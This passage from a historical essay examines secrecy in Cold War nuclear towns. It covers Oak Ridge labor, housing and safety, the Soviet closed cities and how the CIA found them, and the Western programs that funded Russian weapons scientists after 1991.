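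The women's win over Lawrence's team offers only limited support for secrecy. They won by following a procedure, which they could probably have followed just as well had they known its purpose. The plant also depended on Lawrence's team to learn how each new unit behaved, which meant investigating the sort of fluctuation that slowed the team down in the race. A calutron operator had much less room to invent better methods than the soldiers who ran Feynman's calculations at Los Alamos.

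### Turnover and morale

Wages brought many people to Oak Ridge. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kiernan described one woman who was undecided until she heard that the work paid about 78 cents an hour. She then quit her job and bought a bus ticket. She also liked the idea of helping her brother, who was away fighting.

Keeping people was harder. Turnover at Oak Ridge averaged 17 percent among construction workers and 6.6 percent among the workers who ran the plants. These are almost certainly monthly rates, since American employers of the time usually reported turnover by the month. At 17 percent a month, a contractor has to hire the equivalent of its whole workforce about every six months. Two construction workers resigned for every one fired, and among the plant workers the ratio was 1.3 to 1.

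Secrecy can't account for all of the turnover, since builders left far more often than operators, though both were about equally ignorant of the purpose. Construction crews tend to move around, other war industries were competing for the same workers, and living conditions at Oak Ridge drew many complaints. The personnel history lists isolation, scarce housing and crowded transport among the causes.

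Secrecy did take away one usual remedy, which was to tell workers how much the war depended on them. According to the personnel history, Oak Ridge had the most urgent program in the country but could not run that kind of publicity, because it would have had to say what the work was. George Turner, who managed workers there, said on the same radio program as Bufard that he had to assure people their jobs were important without knowing why himself. One man had spent two months watching what he took for smokestacks, which were actually drawing fresh air into the plant. He told Turner that he had never seen any smoke and was leaving because something funny was going on.

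The authorities also interviewed people who wanted to quit and tried to persuade them to stay. Under a wartime labor rule, an employer could refuse a certificate to anyone who left a job where he was still needed, which technically barred him from other employment for 60 days. The authorities organized a great deal of sport as well, and Oak Ridge had 81 softball teams. The town's Recreation and Welfare Association reported that workers needed an extensive leisure program because they never saw the results of their labor and so had nothing to take pride in.

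Workers also had less power to bargain over their conditions. Army representatives attended union meetings in the town and, with the unions' permission, read some of their official correspondence. The Army persuaded unions to postpone many of their petitions for recognition by arguing that public hearings might reveal classified information. It set up its own grievance procedure instead. Most of the plants' workers had to wait until the summer of 1946, a year after the war, to vote on whether they wanted a union.

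### A danger nobody had explained

The most serious known effect of compartmentalization at Oak Ridge was that it made the work unsafe. Feynman said in his 1975 lecture that the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers storing and handling uranium in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident. Nobody had told them about this danger, because explaining it would have meant explaining what the uranium was for.

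Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to fix the safety problems at the plant. The Army preferred to issue rules without explaining them. Feynman argued that the plant could not be safe unless the people running it understood the hazard, since no list of rules would cover every situation they might meet. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the officers resisted, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The officers soon agreed, and once the plant's engineers were told about the hazard, they redesigned their procedures themselves.

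The details may be too neat, as in his story about the soldiers, but the system would naturally produce the mistake he describes. A worker who knows only her own task can't recognize a danger that depends on facts outside it, and neither can a supervisor who knows only his. Los Alamos found the problem because someone who understood the whole process happened to go and look.

### Housing by rank and race

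The Army built its first houses for scientists and gave them fireplaces. As more workers arrived, it switched to housing that was cheaper and faster to build. By the summer of 1945 there were 10,000 family units, 4,000 trailers, 3,000 hutments and 89 dormitories, according to the Department of Energy. White families who had another child could try to move to a larger house, and the largest rented for $73 a month. Gawne, writing for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the more basic "victory cottages", where five workers slept around a coal stove and shared washrooms with their neighbors.

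For $4 a month, the head of an Oak Ridge household could get medical care that included all the children under 19, at a 300-bed hospital with doctors from the Mayo Clinic. Nobody was unemployed. Residents had no real vote in how the town was run, because the councilmen only advised the Army's district engineer.

Black workers got much less than white workers. The project had no official policy of segregation, according to The Marginalian, but it followed local practice in Tennessee, a Jim Crow state. The swimming pool was for whites only, and Black residents had one recreation hall and one movie house. Many lived in a hutment camp that the contractor J.A. Jones began building in June 1943 near the K-25 uranium plant. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *Life in Happy Valley* reports that husbands and wives there could not live together, and that barbed wire surrounded the women's huts, an area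 residents called "The Pen".

Accounts differ on why there were so few Black children in the town. The New Republic says that Oak Ridge's schools did not admit them and they had to travel to nearby Clinton, so many parents left their children behind. The K-25 Atomic History Center and The Daily Beast both say that the authorities did not allow Black workers to bring children, and the center says this ban lasted until after the war. The New Republic's reporter came after the war, when the ban may already have ended, and could have mistaken its effects for the parents' choice.

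Some white laborers also lived in crude huts, as The New Republic pointed out, but white couples could live together and hope for a house. The Army usually gave workers benefits in exchange for accepting controls, and for Black couples those controls included separation from their families. They received the wages but were subject to more controls than anyone else in the town.

### Who felt the strain

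The hospital had five psychiatrists. One of them told The New Republic that he had been very busy before Hiroshima, though almost nobody talked. One man who could not bear the strain told his wife the secret. It was too much for her, so she told a friend, and the authorities quickly dismissed all three. A young scientist said he used to come home from the laboratory unable to tell his wife what he knew. They sat through dinner in silence, began to quarrel over nothing, and finally decided to have a baby.

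These stories come from the small minority who knew, or had a good idea, what Oak Ridge was making. Most residents had no such secret to keep, and their troubles were more ordinary. Marge Shipley counseled women at Y-12. Her 1965 interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Marge Shipley's Interview*, covers housing disputes, long hours, the poverty of women who commuted from surrounding towns, and the grief of those who lost somebody in the war. Some of these problems would have come up at any large war plant, but isolation and the rush to build probably made the housing disputes worse.

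Doctors at the time thought the effects of such towns were worth studying. Eric Kent Clarke, the town psychiatrist, published a report on Oak Ridge in 1946. That September, *Psychiatry in Hanford* (1946) described Hanford, where 60,000 people lived in a "drab, isolated, desert environment" during construction. It argued that such a community needed a planned psychiatric program.

### George Koval

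Compartmentalization did not keep out Soviet intelligence. George Koval was born in Iowa to immigrant parents, who took the family to the Soviet Union in 1932. He studied chemistry in Moscow, joined Soviet military intelligence, and returned to the United States in 1940 under his own name. The Army drafted him in 1943, sent him for technical training, and assigned him to Oak Ridge in 1944 with a valid clearance. Investigators had missed his eight years in the Soviet Union.

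Koval's posting was lucky for Soviet intelligence. He worked in health physics, measuring radiation to protect the staff, which took him through much of the site. A calutron operator saw only one panel of dials, but someone checking for radiation had to know where the radioactive material was and roughly what people were doing with it. In 1945 the Army transferred him to Dayton, Ohio, where another laboratory was making a component of the plutonium bomb.

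Koval left for the Soviet Union in 1948. The FBI investigated him in the 1950s but kept the matter quiet, and the American public learned of him only in November 2007, when President Putin honored him posthumously as a Hero of the Russian Federation. The Russian government said that his reports had considerably shortened the time it took to build the Soviet bomb. It had reason to flatter its own intelligence service, and his contribution is hard to separate from those of Fuchs and the others. During the war, the Army had tens of thousands of people under strict controls at Oak Ridge and did not notice the trained foreign agent among them.

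### Opening the gates

The Atomic Energy Commission opened Oak Ridge to the public in March 1949, eight years before Los Alamos. The plants remained behind their own fences, and the Commission continued to run the town until 1959.

Some residents had not wanted the gates to open, much as people in the Soviet closed cities would later want to keep theirs. Wartime memories help to explain why. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a resident named Jernigan recalled arriving at the construction camp called Happy Valley without knowing where it was. Some 13,000 people lived there, and the barracks had no locks, but the police were everywhere and Jernigan "felt perfectly safe". The women in the Pen, who had lived behind barbed wire inside the same guarded reservation, may have felt differently about being fenced in.

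## Sarov and the Soviet closed nuclear cities, 1946 to 1991

The Soviet Union made scientists work under guard long before it had a nuclear program. In May 1930 the secret police and the national economic council issued secret instructions for using engineers convicted of "wrecking", the official word for sabotage. The prisoners were to work on secret-police premises, with the books and equipment they needed, and repair the damage they had supposedly done. Russians called these prison laboratories sharashkas, from a slang term for a slapdash or bluffing outfit.

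In the early 1930s about nineteen specialists in plague and tularemia worked on biological weapons in a former convent at Suzdal. Andrei Tupolev and Sergei Korolev, who later became chief designer of the Soviet space program, both designed aircraft as prisoners. Inmates of these prison laboratories, called sharashkas, lived much better than most prisoners, mainly because they were spared hard labor. About 10 million people passed through the Soviet labor camps, according to the Sakharov Center, and sharashka inmates knew they could be sent there instead. They could not refuse anything, whereas American physicists had talked Groves out of a military laboratory because they were free not to come.

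One sharashka, Laboratory B, became part of the nuclear program. It opened in 1946 beside Lake Sungul in the Urals, under a colonel from the interior ministry. Most of its Soviet scientists were political prisoners or exiles, and up to 26 Germans worked alongside them. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky ran its department of radiation biology. The secret police had arrested him in 1945, and malnutrition on the way to a labor camp and in the camp had damaged his eyesight. In 1947 the general in charge of the laboratory had him brought to Sungul. His wife and son joined him there the next year, while he was still serving a ten-year sentence, and the family lived in a house as good as those planned for the Germans.

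Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities took their physical isolation and deliberately obscure vocabulary from the camps. He cites documents from April 1948, when officials changed how people addressed mail to Ozersk, and from May, when the interior ministry gave code names to its special camps. Unlike prisoners, residents of the closed cities drew salaries and had no sentence to serve, but for the first few years they could not leave either.

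### KB-11

During the war, Igor Kurchatov had permission to hire as many scientists as he wanted for the bomb project, but Moscow had nowhere to house them. After the war, he looked for a better site with the physicist Yuli Khariton and General Pavel Zernov. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), they chose Sarov, a small town about 250 miles from Moscow with a monastery that the authorities had closed after the revolution. Design Bureau No. 11, or KB-11, began there on April 13, 1946, with Zernov as director and Khariton as chief designer. The nearest city was Arzamas, and residents called their town "Los Arzamas".

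Prisoners did most of the construction. Bukharin puts their number at about 10,000 at Sarov and more than 20,000 at Ozersk in late 1947, and over 27,000 at Zheleznogorsk in 1953. At Sarov, the authorities executed a group of convicts who tried to escape. Officials at Ozersk had orders to use only trusted prisoners, which ruled out political prisoners, Germans, Ukrainians and Balts, but they did not always comply.

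To protect the secret, the authorities restricted the builders even after they left. When prisoners finished their sentences, the authorities sent them to live in the far north or Central Asia, and let some of them return to central Russia only in 1955. Soldiers who worked on construction signed a promise to keep silent for 25 years. The security services also had instructions to keep discharged soldiers on as civilians and move them to other secret projects. Khariton acknowledged in a 1993 interview that prisoners had built his town, but according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive he indicated that this did not trouble him.

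By 1948 the authorities had sealed Sarov off. A double fence enclosed 232 square kilometers, including the town, much forest and several separately fenced technical areas. A 1947 decree provided 1,400 guards. Residents of a special zone beyond the outer fence needed permits, and outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms there.

Bukharin lists ten nuclear cities, all of which the government founded within about a decade:

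| Main function | City | Soviet postal name | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Sarov (also assembled warheads) | Arzamas-16 | 1946 |
| Weapons design | Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 (laboratory from 1955) |
| Plutonium | Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 |
| Plutonium | Seversk (also enriched uranium) | Tomsk-7 | 1949 |
| Plutonium | Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 |
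| Enriched uranium | Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 |
| Enriched uranium | Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 |
| Warhead assembly | Lesnoy (enriched uranium until the late 1950s) | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 |
| Warhead assembly | Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 |
| Warhead assembly | Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 |

Only two of the ten were mainly research towns. The other eight were factory towns, closer to Oak Ridge than to Los Alamos.

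### Living at a post-office box

The postal names combined a nearby city's name with a number, and officials kept changing them. Sarov was first called Arzamas-60, until the authorities noticed that the number might reveal the town's location, 60 kilometers from Arzamas. According to Gateway to Russia, it was also called Gorky-130 and Arzamas-75 at various times.

Residents' identity papers listed the nearest regional center as their home. Nadezhda Kutepova was born in Ozersk, but her passport lists Chelyabinsk. When she went to stay with her grandmother in the 1970s and 1980s, her parents told her never to say where she came from and to get away as soon as she could from anyone who asked. New arrivals signed an agreement not to name the city, its plants, or nearby rivers and lakes. Adults had a cover story ready for trips beyond the checkpoint.

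In documents, the code word for uranium was "lead", "tar", "phosphorus" or "bismuth", depending on the plant and the year. At Sarov, a neutron was called a "zero point". Scientists there wrote their reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists.

### When residents could leave

In the first years, officials took away residents' passports, and residents could rarely leave except on business. To leave for a medical or family emergency, they had to submit documents proving it, propose a route and sign a secrecy pledge, and security officers checked how long the trip lasted. The authorities also banned personal telephone calls to the outside, censored all mail, and encouraged newcomers to keep in touch with fewer of their old friends.

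The rules eased in 1954, when a plant's director, together with the KGB, could begin letting selected workers leave for vacation, treatment or study, although officials still had to approve the route. In 1957 all residents got long-term passes. Bukharin writes that a pass allowed a day outside at any time, while Gateway to Russia reports that trips were at first limited to one a week. The two accounts may describe different towns or months. A resident who came back late could lose the pass for three months, a mild punishment compared with what people had feared a few years earlier.

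The strictest travel rules at Los Alamos lasted about a year and a half, while Sarov's residents waited until 1954 for the first relaxation and until 1957 for passes. Politics probably had a lot to do with the timing. Stalin died in March 1953, and the new leaders executed his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, who had run the bomb project. The purges that followed removed many security officers from the nuclear program. Bukharin also points out that by 1957 the Soviet Union had a credible nuclear deterrent, so a leak would have done less damage.

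Allowing residents out on day trips does not seem to have exposed the most important technical secret of the period, centrifuge enrichment at Novouralsk. The enrichment began with a pilot plant in 1957, the year the passes were introduced, and American analysts had still not detected it in 1964. Residents remained under KGB surveillance and bound by their promises of silence, so this is an argument against confinement but not against security in general.

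### What residents got

Sarov's scientists lived well almost from the start. Lev Altshuler, a physicist there, recalled very large salaries, good supplies of food and goods, and families who lacked nothing. He called the nuclear sites the "white archipelago". Leading scientists and managers had villas on leafy streets, usually shared by two families. Some workers lived in prefabricated houses taken from Germany and Finland as war reparations. Residents were protected from military service. In the 1950s the town added a hospital, schools, a cinema and a "house of culture", or community arts center.

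Ozersk took longer to become comfortable. In its early years it lacked basic services, and many residents drank heavily. After Stalin's death, architects designed new apartments, shops and movie theaters, and people there got a five-day week and resorts reserved for nuclear workers. At one point they owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

Gateway to Russia puts the pay supplement in the closed towns at 15 to 20 percent, less than the 30 percent Brown reports for Ozersk. The figures may cover different years, and hers compares workers in Ozersk with those nearby. The supplement probably mattered less than the shops, because Soviet workers often had nothing to spend extra rubles on, whereas food reached the closed towns without interruption.

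Crime was below the national average, partly because the fence and the permit system kept out former prisoners and anyone else the authorities disliked. Konstantin, who grew up in Ozersk, first saw a beggar at six, on a family trip to another city. He remembered it as "a real shock".

One large grievance among scientists was that moving to Sarov could mean losing the residence permit that Soviet citizens needed to live in Moscow. The government gave senior people apartments and summer houses in or near the capital, but ordinary scientists and engineers did not get these. Some prominent scientists left Sarov to keep their Moscow permits. Later, recruiters attracted young scientists by promising them an apartment and a permit in the capital. Many in the first generation had expected to go home once they had tested a bomb.

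### Brown's bargain

In *Plutopia* (2013), Brown argues that both superpowers were able to run plutonium plants because residents gave up rights in exchange for comforts. A plant needed careful operators who would stay for years in a dangerous job, and family life in an exclusive town kept them there. The operators came to trust the plant's managers and asked few questions about radiation.

The best evidence for her argument comes from polls in 1989 and 1999, in which the people of Ozersk voted to keep their city closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. The first poll came before the Soviet Union broke up, so fear of the disorder and unpaid wages of the 1990s can't explain that result.

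The bargain fits the later decades better than the early ones. Ozersk offered few consumer comforts before 1953, yet its workers had already made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. In those years, it must have been mainly fear, patriotism and the lack of any way out that kept them working. The bargain also fits Ozersk better than Sarov, where scientists compared their situation with life in Moscow and often preferred the latter.

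Calling it a trade implies that people knew what they were giving up. They knew about the fence and the censors, but secrecy kept them from learning much about the radiation. The museum reports that residents of Ozersk had a higher life expectancy than the national average, but this is weak evidence against Brown because officials had chosen these people for the work, and they had steady food and good doctors. They could easily have outlived other Soviet citizens even if the plant shortened their lives.

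Historians also differ over where the closed city came from. The title of Brown's 2011 article, *The closed nuclear city and Big Brother: made in America*, points to the United States, while Siddiqi traces the closed city's main features to Stalin's camps. Richland and Ozersk did offer similar comforts, but the Soviet police had years of practice at fencing people in and giving places false names, so they needed no American example for that.

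### Work inside the Installation

The physicist Andrei Sakharov visited Sarov in 1949 and soon moved there to work on the hydrogen bomb. A colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, warned him that there were secrets everywhere and that "the less you know that doesn't concern you, the better off you'll be". Zeldovich said Khariton had taken on the burden of knowing it all. Because of this, Khariton had bodyguards around the clock, and he later recalled that "Beria's people were everywhere".

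Compartmentalization was even tighter at the plants. Mikhail Gladyshev ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk. His workers put plutonium paste into a box and sent it to the next plant without knowing how much plutonium it contained. Even after he became the plant's chief engineer, Gladyshev did not know the production plan, which only the director could see. He thought the security service's demands "bordered on insanity" and often threatened his workers' safety.

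The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over three years after KB-11 was founded. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, this was nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted. KB-11's scientists had Fuchs's description of the American bomb, and in the early 1990s some veterans of Soviet intelligence claimed most of the credit for their own service. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected this claim and insisted that Soviet physicists had made the bomb.

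Khariton was defending his life's work, but the spies could only have supplied part of what the program needed. Kurchatov's scientists needed a working laboratory to check the stolen information before they could trust it, and they still had to have a plutonium plant built. The speed with which the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb is therefore poor evidence that isolation helps scientists do original research. The hydrogen bomb is a better test, since Sakharov and his colleagues at Sarov worked out much of its design themselves.

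In 1955 the government set up a second weapons laboratory in the Urals, which absorbed Laboratory B and around which the closed city of Snezhinsk grew. The United States had done much the same in 1952, when it founded a laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. A rival was especially useful because the work was secret. Khariton's designers could not publish their work or get criticism from outside physicists, so until 1955 almost nobody could point out a better way to build a bomb. A second site also meant that a single attack could not kill most of the country's bomb designers.

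Despite Sarov's isolation, its scientists thought about politics, and by 1968 Sakharov was writing an essay on war, the environment and freedom of expression. Time's *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs, describes how he flew to Moscow on April 1 with a typed copy and gave it to the historian Roy Medvedev, who planned to make a dozen or more carbon copies. The two men wrote notes to each other in case anyone was listening. Medvedev warned him that some copies might end up abroad, and Sakharov said he had taken that into account. On May 18 Sakharov told Khariton about the essay. Foreign newspapers printed it that summer, and the authorities barred him from secret work.

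Sakharov, Sarov's most famous resident, gave away no weapons secrets, but the state lost one of its best designers and he became its most famous dissident. His essay got out because a senior scientist could fly to Moscow and see his friends. That would have been much harder in 1950, but the government could hardly have confined such people for life and expected them to keep inventing.

### The river and the explosion

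The plant at Ozersk began dumping radioactive waste into the Techa River in 1949. Villagers downstream drank from the river, watered their animals there and caught its fish. Unlike the residents of Ozersk, they had not agreed to any bargain and did not get the apartments or shops. Warning them properly would have meant telling them about the plant, which did not officially exist. The dumping caused a health crisis both in Ozersk and in the villages along the river.

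On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste at the same plant exploded after its cooling system failed. The blast spread radioactive material over a long strip of land to the northeast, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out without telling them the real reason. The disaster is known as the Kyshtym accident, after the nearest town that appeared on maps.

News of the accident came out slowly and from abroad. Zhores Medvedev, a biologist living in exile in London, described it in a British magazine in 1976, but some Western nuclear experts refused to believe him. The Soviet government did not admit to the accident until 1989. According to Bukharin, the censors allowed honest publications about the state of the nuclear industry only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 forced them to.

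Secrecy hid these harms and also made them worse. The visitor from Los Alamos who spotted dangerous practices at Oak Ridge could take the problem to Oppenheimer. But Gladyshev said that his workers risked losing both their health and their freedom, which gave them good reason not to complain. Doctors who did not know what their patients had been exposed to could not easily warn anyone, and engineers elsewhere could not learn from accidents that officials did not acknowledge.

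### How the CIA found the cities

Western intelligence got its first good leads from the letters of German scientists and technicians. The Soviet Union had recruited or taken well over a hundred of them for nuclear work, and let them write home through a single Moscow post-office box. Lowenhaupt, who analyzed the Soviet nuclear program for the CIA, describes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* how he and other American and British analysts used this mail.

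One group, under the biophysicist Hans Born, had disappeared from a town near Moscow in 1948. Censors cut so much from the group's letters that the writers resorted to describing the weather. British analysts compared each description with weather charts for that day and marked every part of the Soviet Union that matched. After about a dozen letters, only a stretch of the Urals matched all of them.

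Then a scientist named Rintelen wrote home about his journey. He had spent December 10 in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow. He reached a large town on the 12th, waited there until the next day, and then traveled five hours by train and two hours by bus. The analysts used railway timetables to eliminate routes until only Kyshtym remained. Born's group was at Laboratory B, close to the plutonium plant at Ozersk.

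Most of the Germans went home in 1955, after a cooling-off period of about three years on the Black Sea. Interrogators still got a great deal of technical detail from those who would talk. The National Security Archive, a research institute, has published three declassified CIA reports based entirely on such interviews. Some returnees revealed more than they realized. Born's colleagues, for example, said that their radioactive samples came from a place called Techa, where analysts already suspected there was a reactor. A village of that name had disappeared from the interior ministry's published list of administrative centers in 1950.

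Deleting names was a poor way to hide places. By 1952 every administrative center in one area near Krasnoyarsk had disappeared from the same list, and anyone with an old edition could see which names were missing. Flerov had noticed in much the same way that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

The search for the city near Tomsk, now Seversk, shows how little evidence analysts sometimes had. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that his evidence in 1957 was three reports and a fur hat. Two reports were thin. In one, a blacksmith said that local people joked about calling the town "Atomsk". The third came from a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor north of Tomsk. In the spring of 1949 he had seen about 12,000 prisoners pass through a bathhouse in eight days on their way to a fenced-off site, and his supervisor had told him the site would be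 an atomic plant.

American laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on the hat, which belonged to a man who had recently lived in Tomsk. The traces contained no uranium-236, which forms in reactors and nuclear explosions, so they had not come from either. The most likely source was an enrichment plant nearby. Lowenhaupt chose the tailor's site as a target for the U-2 spy plane, which photographed a complex of about 40 square miles there on August 21, 1957.

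The Soviet reliance on prisoners had therefore helped to reveal the site. Gulag labor let the government build quickly in remote places, but it also meant moving thousands of people at once, in view of other prisoners who might one day return to Germany. Security officers had carefully considered what the convicts on the site might say, but a tailor sewing the officers' uniforms a few kilometers away was easier to overlook.

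The Soviet government supplied the next clue at a conference in Geneva in 1958. Its delegates wanted credit for a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia", but the film they showed about it revealed the inside of a weapons plant. Lowenhaupt recounts in *Somewhere in Siberia* that American engineers photographed the screen from their seats. Analysts matched the buildings to the U-2 pictures of Tomsk. They counted 2,100 fuel rods on the control panels and calculated from the building's known size that the rods were about eight and a half inches apart, close to the spacing they expected in a plutonium production reactor.

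Aerial photography had limits. Clouds ruined the flight over Krasnoyarsk. Photo interpreters needed months to understand plants that Soviet engineers had designed in their own way, and they depended on the returned Germans for help. American intelligence knew by 1959 that Lesnoy existed but learned its purpose only later. In 1965 it still could not determine how efficiently the Soviet enrichment plants worked, and therefore how much uranium they produced. After 1963, when a treaty moved nuclear tests underground, analysts also lost most of the radioactive debris they had used to learn about Soviet bomb designs.

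The CIA had no known spy inside Sarov comparable to Fuchs. In 1967 the KGB reported that it had caught a technician from a secret nuclear site who was trying to pass information to foreigners. This is only one report, and the KGB had an interest in advertising its successes, but the case at least shows that a closed city could produce a would-be spy.

Some of the best-hidden sites were in open cities. Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew in the 1960s about the institutes and factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other large cities that designed or made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. They had no reactors or huge power plants to draw attention, and from the air they looked like any other Soviet factory. Sarov was fenced and left off maps, but the CIA had it on its list by 1965, 25 years before Soviet newspaper readers first learned about it in November 1990.

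## The Soviet nuclear cities after 1991 and the programs to keep scientists from leaving

Residents of the Soviet nuclear cities accepted living behind a fence partly because they had better pay and fuller shops than other citizens. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Russian government kept the cities fenced but often failed to pay wages. State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Ball, a security analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory.

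### When the wages stopped

The nuclear cities had few employers outside the nuclear industry, so entire towns suffered when money from Moscow stopped arriving. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by the GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditors, cites the Russian nuclear ministry's estimate that about 760,000 people lived in the ten cities. About 122,000 of them worked in the main nuclear enterprises, and most of the rest were the workers' families or the teachers and support staff who served them. Outsiders who might have started businesses needed a permit just to visit.

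For the first time, residents faced severe shortages of goods. In August 1994, The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites* reported that workers in the closed cities of Siberia and the Urals had gone four months without pay. Employees of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk wrote to President Boris Yeltsin to complain that their institution was falling apart.

Vladimir Nechai, a theoretical physicist, had directed that laboratory for eight years. His deputy told Reeves (1996), in *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*, that the laboratory had written to the president, the parliament and the prime minister and received no reply. According to AIP's *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists*, a January 1997 magazine report, Nechai told the director of Los Alamos that he had used bank loans to pay his workers. On October 30, 1996, when the staff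 had gone about five months without wages, he apparently shot himself in his office. He left a note for his wife asking to be buried in the town.

Nobody can be certain of his reasons. Boris Murashkin, a physicist at Snezhinsk, thought the main one was possibly "his pain in facing workers who haven't been paid". The Jamestown Foundation's *Scientists Appeal to Russian Government* (1996) reported that, the day after the death, Russian nuclear scientists publicly called on the government to fund their institutes. Vladimir Belugin, the director at Sarov, had resigned a few weeks earlier. Scientists attributed his resignation to ill health, but Belugin had also admitted frustration with the ministry.

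The two weapons laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, nevertheless kept most of their people. In early 1997 they still had about 75 percent of their 1980s staff level, although weapons design was by then less than a fifth of the work. Many open institutions lost a larger share of their staff, and sooner. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 31 percent in Russian industrial science and 35 percent in higher education. Staff at the two laboratories may have been more loyal, but they also lived in towns where it was hard to change employers without moving away.

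Most of those who gave up weapons work seem to have stayed in Russia. Glenn Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that tens of thousands of them left their laboratories to try to make a living as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Schweitzer had been the first director of the largest Western aid program for these scientists, so he knew the subject well but also had a stake in it.

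### Three programs

Western governments worried most about scientists who might sell what they knew to states such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1991 the U.S. National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 60,000 people in the former Soviet Union had worrying expertise in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The National Academies later pointed out that just one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do great harm, and that they could pass on information while traveling or over the internet without emigrating.

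The main program to keep scientists from leaving was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Governments agreed to create it in November 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994, with a sister center in Ukraine. Former weapons scientists worked on peaceful projects in fields such as reactor safety, vaccines and pollution control. The center paid each of them directly, so the money did not pass through the nuclear ministry or the laboratory directors, who might have used it for something else.

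By early 1997 the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow had received $140 million from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Sweden, and was paying 1,300 of the 5,000 scientists at Snezhinsk. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that the United States alone appropriated $227 million for the ISTC and its counterpart in Ukraine between 1994 and May 2001. It also reports that 590 projects had American funding and that scientists earned $20 to $22 a day.

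The drawback of direct payment was that scientists did civilian work for the ISTC while staying at institutes that still designed weapons. Lincoln Daily News (2011) quoted a critic who thought that supporting these institutes had probably undone whatever good the center did. Others in the same report said Russia's weapons institutes were a minor threat compared with Iran or North Korea, and credited the center with creating a civilian research community almost from nothing. By then Russia had decided to leave the ISTC, and the center later moved to Kazakhstan.

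The U.S. Department of Energy started a second program, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), in 1994. It aimed to supplement scientists' salaries in the short term and find them private-sector jobs in the long term. An American national laboratory would propose a project with a former Soviet institute. In the later and larger part of the program, an American company had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind. After several rounds of review, the money went tax-free to the participants' bank accounts through the ISTC or a similar body.

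Much of the early money never reached the scientists. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of a 1999 GAO report, notes that one of the Energy Department's programs had spent 63 percent of its funding in the United States. The department then limited the American laboratories to 35 percent of the funding for each IPP project. In 2007, scientists in Russia and Ukraine told GAO that they still regularly waited between three months and a year to be paid for completed work, which probably made the programs less helpful to those whose employers also paid late.

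### Who got the money

The Department of Energy claimed that IPP had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) checked the payment records of 97 projects and found that 3,472 of the 6,453 participants, or 54 percent, had not claimed any weapons experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The records also listed 972 participants born in 1970 or later, who were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Some of them may also be among the 3,472.

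The 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole program, because GAO chose 207 of the 929 projects by judgment rather than at random and could analyze payments for only 97 of them. Participants also reported their own backgrounds. Three American laboratory officials said that Russian law prohibited asking about weapons work, and some thought that scientists were under orders not to discuss it, so some of the 3,472 may have had experience they did not mention. On the other hand, GAO found one project whose Russian leader said that neither he nor his institute had ever done biological weapons research, although an American official had been confident that the institute had. The department canceled the project.

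The claims about private jobs were even weaker. The department reported 2,790 jobs, but nearly a third were part-time, and it did not independently check the numbers. Officials at one Moscow institute had reported 350 jobs but could account for no more than 160. An American company had estimated its number of jobs by dividing its spending at the institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office.

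By 2007 Russia had less need of the program. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said that salaries were arriving regularly and that there was little danger of their scientists moving to countries of concern. A senior Russian nuclear official called the program irrelevant. Many of the institutes worried instead about losing people to the United States and Western Europe, and ten said that IPP money, which was intended to redirect Soviet weapons scientists, helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The Department of Energy answered that hostile states might still try to recruit particular people, and it did not want to reconsider whether the program was needed. Congress had appropriated $28 million for the program that year, and the department had about $30 million unspent.

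The third program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, targeted the closed cities themselves. It began in September 1998 with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Russia planned to shrink its weapons complex and expected to need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs in the ten cities within several years. By December 2000 the initiative had spent $15.9 million, about 70 percent of it in the United States, and its projects employed about 370 people. Most of the scientists among them worked part-time and still drew a Russian salary for weapons work.

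About half of the initiative's projects paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges, and were not designed to create jobs for weapons scientists. The Department of Energy thought these projects would make the towns more attractive to investors, but none of the people in industry whom GAO asked said that such improvements would make them more likely to invest. The initiative did help turn several weapons-assembly buildings at Sarov into commercial space, and it set up a computing center there.

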